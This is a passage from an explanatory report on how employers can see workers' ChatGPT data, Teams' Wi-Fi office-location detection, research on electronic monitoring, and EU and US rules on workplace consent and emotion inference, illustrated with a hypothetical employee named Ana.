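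OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns employees that an administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain or delete their prompts, files, answers and conversation history. What an employer can do depends on its plan, its settings and the law. On Enterprise accounts, an ordinary administrator doesn't automatically get the most sensitive permissions, and only a workspace owner can create the credentials for them.

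| Data | What the employer can see |
|---|---|
| Usage reports (Enterprise) | Each member's message count, rank and active days, but no message text |
| Conversations (Enterprise) | Full messages, through tools that a workspace owner has authorised |
| Conversations (Business) | Usage analytics don't show them, and the plan has no workspace data export |
| Computer History's memory files | OpenAI describes no administrator's view of them, but they sit unencrypted on what is often the employer's Mac |

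Employers' access to the memory files is the least clear. OpenAI doesn't mention the files in its general descriptions of administrators' access, so Ana shouldn't assume that her manager has a page showing her timeline. But many firms install management software on the computers they issue, and it could copy the files if it had enough access.

Memories can also reach the employer through ordinary chats. Kaspersky notes that OpenAI stores summaries used in a conversation under the same rules as the rest of that conversation, so an answer that mentioned Ana's scan could appear in the employer's logs.

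She can't prevent this by locking the chat. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the logs include locked chats, because the PIN controls access only within ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, but an employer can download them continuously and keep them longer.

The usage reports could affect Ana's work sooner, because more people can open them. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists a column that ranks each member by the number of messages they sent. A manager could easily read this as a ranking of who has adopted AI. If Ana had to explain less because of Computer History, she might send fewer messages and rank lower.

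Other companies offer to connect AI use to output. Worklytics' *ChatGPT Enterprise Analytics* advertises comparisons of heavy and light AI users on focus time, meeting load and engineering output. A firm could reasonably use these comparisons to find out whether its assistant is worth paying for. It could also decide that light users aren't trying. Employees who expect to be judged this way have a reason to send the assistant messages they don't need.

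### Office Wi-Fi and Microsoft Teams

Microsoft Teams can make a much simpler inference about whether someone is in the office. When an employee's computer joins the company's Wi-Fi, Teams can set their work location to the right building. McReynolds (2026), writing for Microsoft, says this is meant to help employees coordinate work in person. Ana could check whether a colleague was in the office before taking the train.

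Microsoft (2025) added the feature to its public roadmap in April 2025, and by 10 June 2026 the roadmap listed it as rolling out worldwide. The feature is off by default, although Microsoft recommends that companies turn it on. Teams clears a person's location when their working hours end and doesn't update it if they connect after hours.

Administrators can choose between two modes for the feature, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. In Ask mode, Teams doesn't share an employee's location until they agree. In Inform mode, it shows a banner and shares the location unless the employee opts out. Microsoft (2026) described the feature as "opt-in" in January, which is now true only of Ask mode. Topedia's *Configure work location auto-detection via WLAN in Microsoft Places and Teams* (2026) reports that Ask mode is the default.

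Both modes also require the employee to let Teams use the computer's location service. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Teams will auto detect when you're at the office via Wi-Fi* (2026) confirms that company policy can't override a refusal, but adds that an employer could make a rule requiring employees to allow access.

The location permission has another weakness. Teams already uses it for other things, including companies' emergency calling policies, and Microsoft doesn't ask again once someone has answered the request. In Inform mode, someone who agreed years ago so that emergency calls would work could therefore get only a banner as new notice. They can still opt out in Teams without withdrawing the older permission.

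According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's workplace check-in via Wi-Fi tracks who's in the office*, Microsoft says it doesn't store the signal as a location history. This makes it harder to look up where an employee was last month, but a manager could still check every morning and write it down. Many employers could already check their network logs to see who had connected, but Teams shows the information to people who would never have asked the IT department for it.

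The label can also mislead them. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's controversial Wi‑Fi tracking in Teams is back*, Teams shows people as "Remote" when they aren't connected to one of the company's configured networks. If Ana spent the day at a client's office, she could appear to be working from home.

### What research on monitoring found

The largest body of evidence concerns electronic performance monitoring, in which employers use technology to observe and record how people work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes to their jobs when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

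The performance result contradicts a common reason for monitoring and some earlier research. Siegel's dissertation on monitoring summarised earlier studies as finding mostly harmful effects on well-being and attitudes but positive effects on performance. Individual employers may still see gains that do not show up in an average across many jobs and kinds of monitoring.

Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* reviews research that links close monitoring to lower job satisfaction, particularly when employers use the data to punish people or monitor them continuously or unpredictably. Some of this evidence is correlational, and employers may monitor more where workers are already unhappy.

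These findings apply only partly to an assistant like Computer History. The stress result probably applies to some extent, since it held across many forms of monitoring and Ana's assistant observes her all day. But people who can pause the software and read its notes may feel less stress than call-centre workers who can do neither. The performance result applies least, because an assistant might raise Ana's output by linking her documents even if being observed had no effect on it.

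*Algorithmic versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) suggests that the purpose of monitoring strongly affects how people react to it. Its experiments compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by people. In one, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI apparently monitored them and told them to produce more. About 30% of those monitored by the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person. In another, people who believed an AI was monitoring them came up with fewer ideas. The difference in reactions largely disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's monitoring as a way to help workers develop rather than to evaluate them.

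That is encouraging for assistants, because companies introduce them as help. But participants had to believe the stated purpose only for the length of an experiment. Ana would have years to find out whether her firm kept to that purpose, and one colleague's bad review based on usage figures could change how the whole office felt about the software. None of this research tested an assistant that observed employees in the background and helped them with their own work.

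### Consent at work in Europe

European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board says that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing that refusing will count against them. The board therefore considers consent a problematic legal basis for most data processing at work.

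The European Data Protection Board considers employees' consent unlikely to be freely given, but it allows exceptions when refusal has no adverse consequences. In the board's example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere in the building. A firm could try to meet that standard for an assistant by not telling managers who has opted in and never using the assistant's data in performance reviews. Employees who refused would still go without the assistant's help, and that would be harder to make up for.

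On 20 August 2026, OpenAI extended Computer History to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but only for Enterprise users. It therefore reached Europe first through employers, the setting in which regulators consider users' consent weakest.

The second permission is still worth having, because an employer can offer this opt-in as an additional protection while relying on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in efficient work. The employer would then have to show that the observation was necessary and that its interest outweighed the harm to Ana. If an Appshot would work nearly as well, logging her input all day would be hard to justify. The employer would still need one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data to process the note about her scan.

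Some countries give employees a collective say in how they are monitored. Topedia notes that the Teams feature attracted particular attention in Germany, where an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Employees elect the council, and it can demand limits that Ana might not dare to ask for alone, such as Ask mode for Teams and a ban on using message counts in appraisals.

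### Inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the employee consents.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types. An assistant that judged from Ana's typing rhythm that she was upset would fall under the ban, but one that reached the same conclusion from the words of her email would not. This is odd, because her words probably reveal more than her typing rhythm. The distinction matters for any assistant that logs keystrokes, because the same log contains both the text and its timing.

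The exceptions are narrow. Under the guidelines, an employer can't use the medical exception to monitor stress or burnout in general. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so an employer doesn't need an exception to detect a pilot's or driver's fatigue.

An assistant that holds back messages while Ana is on the phone doesn't need to infer an emotion. It is less clear whether an assistant would be permitted to try to detect concentration from her typing, because the guidelines treat emotion recognition that infers students' attention as prohibited in schools.

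The Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, but doesn't ban it. It requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. Software that only helped Ana find her files would probably fall outside that category. If the firm began using the assistant's memories to score employees, it would be putting the same data to a high-risk use.

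### State laws in the United States

American state laws mostly require employers to tell workers about monitoring, not to give them a choice. New York's law, in force since May 2022, requires employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use to notify new employees in writing, get an acknowledgement and post the notice where people can see it. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice. Ana could sign the acknowledgement and still have no right to refuse the monitoring. If her firm provided an assistant but never looked at the data, the firm might argue that it wasn't monitoring her.

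Illinois requires companies to obtain a written release before collecting biometric identifiers such as voiceprints or scans of face geometry, but the law expressly allows employers to make signing the release a condition of employment. European regulators, by contrast, treat that kind of pressure as a reason to doubt consent.

California gives employees more protection than most states. Since 2023, its privacy law has given employees of larger businesses the right to see, correct and in some cases delete the personal information their employer holds. From January 2027, new regulations will also require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about their work, including pay, promotion and dismissal, and often to let those people opt out. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they might not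 apply if Ana's manager read her productivity score and then used their own judgment to decide on her promotion.
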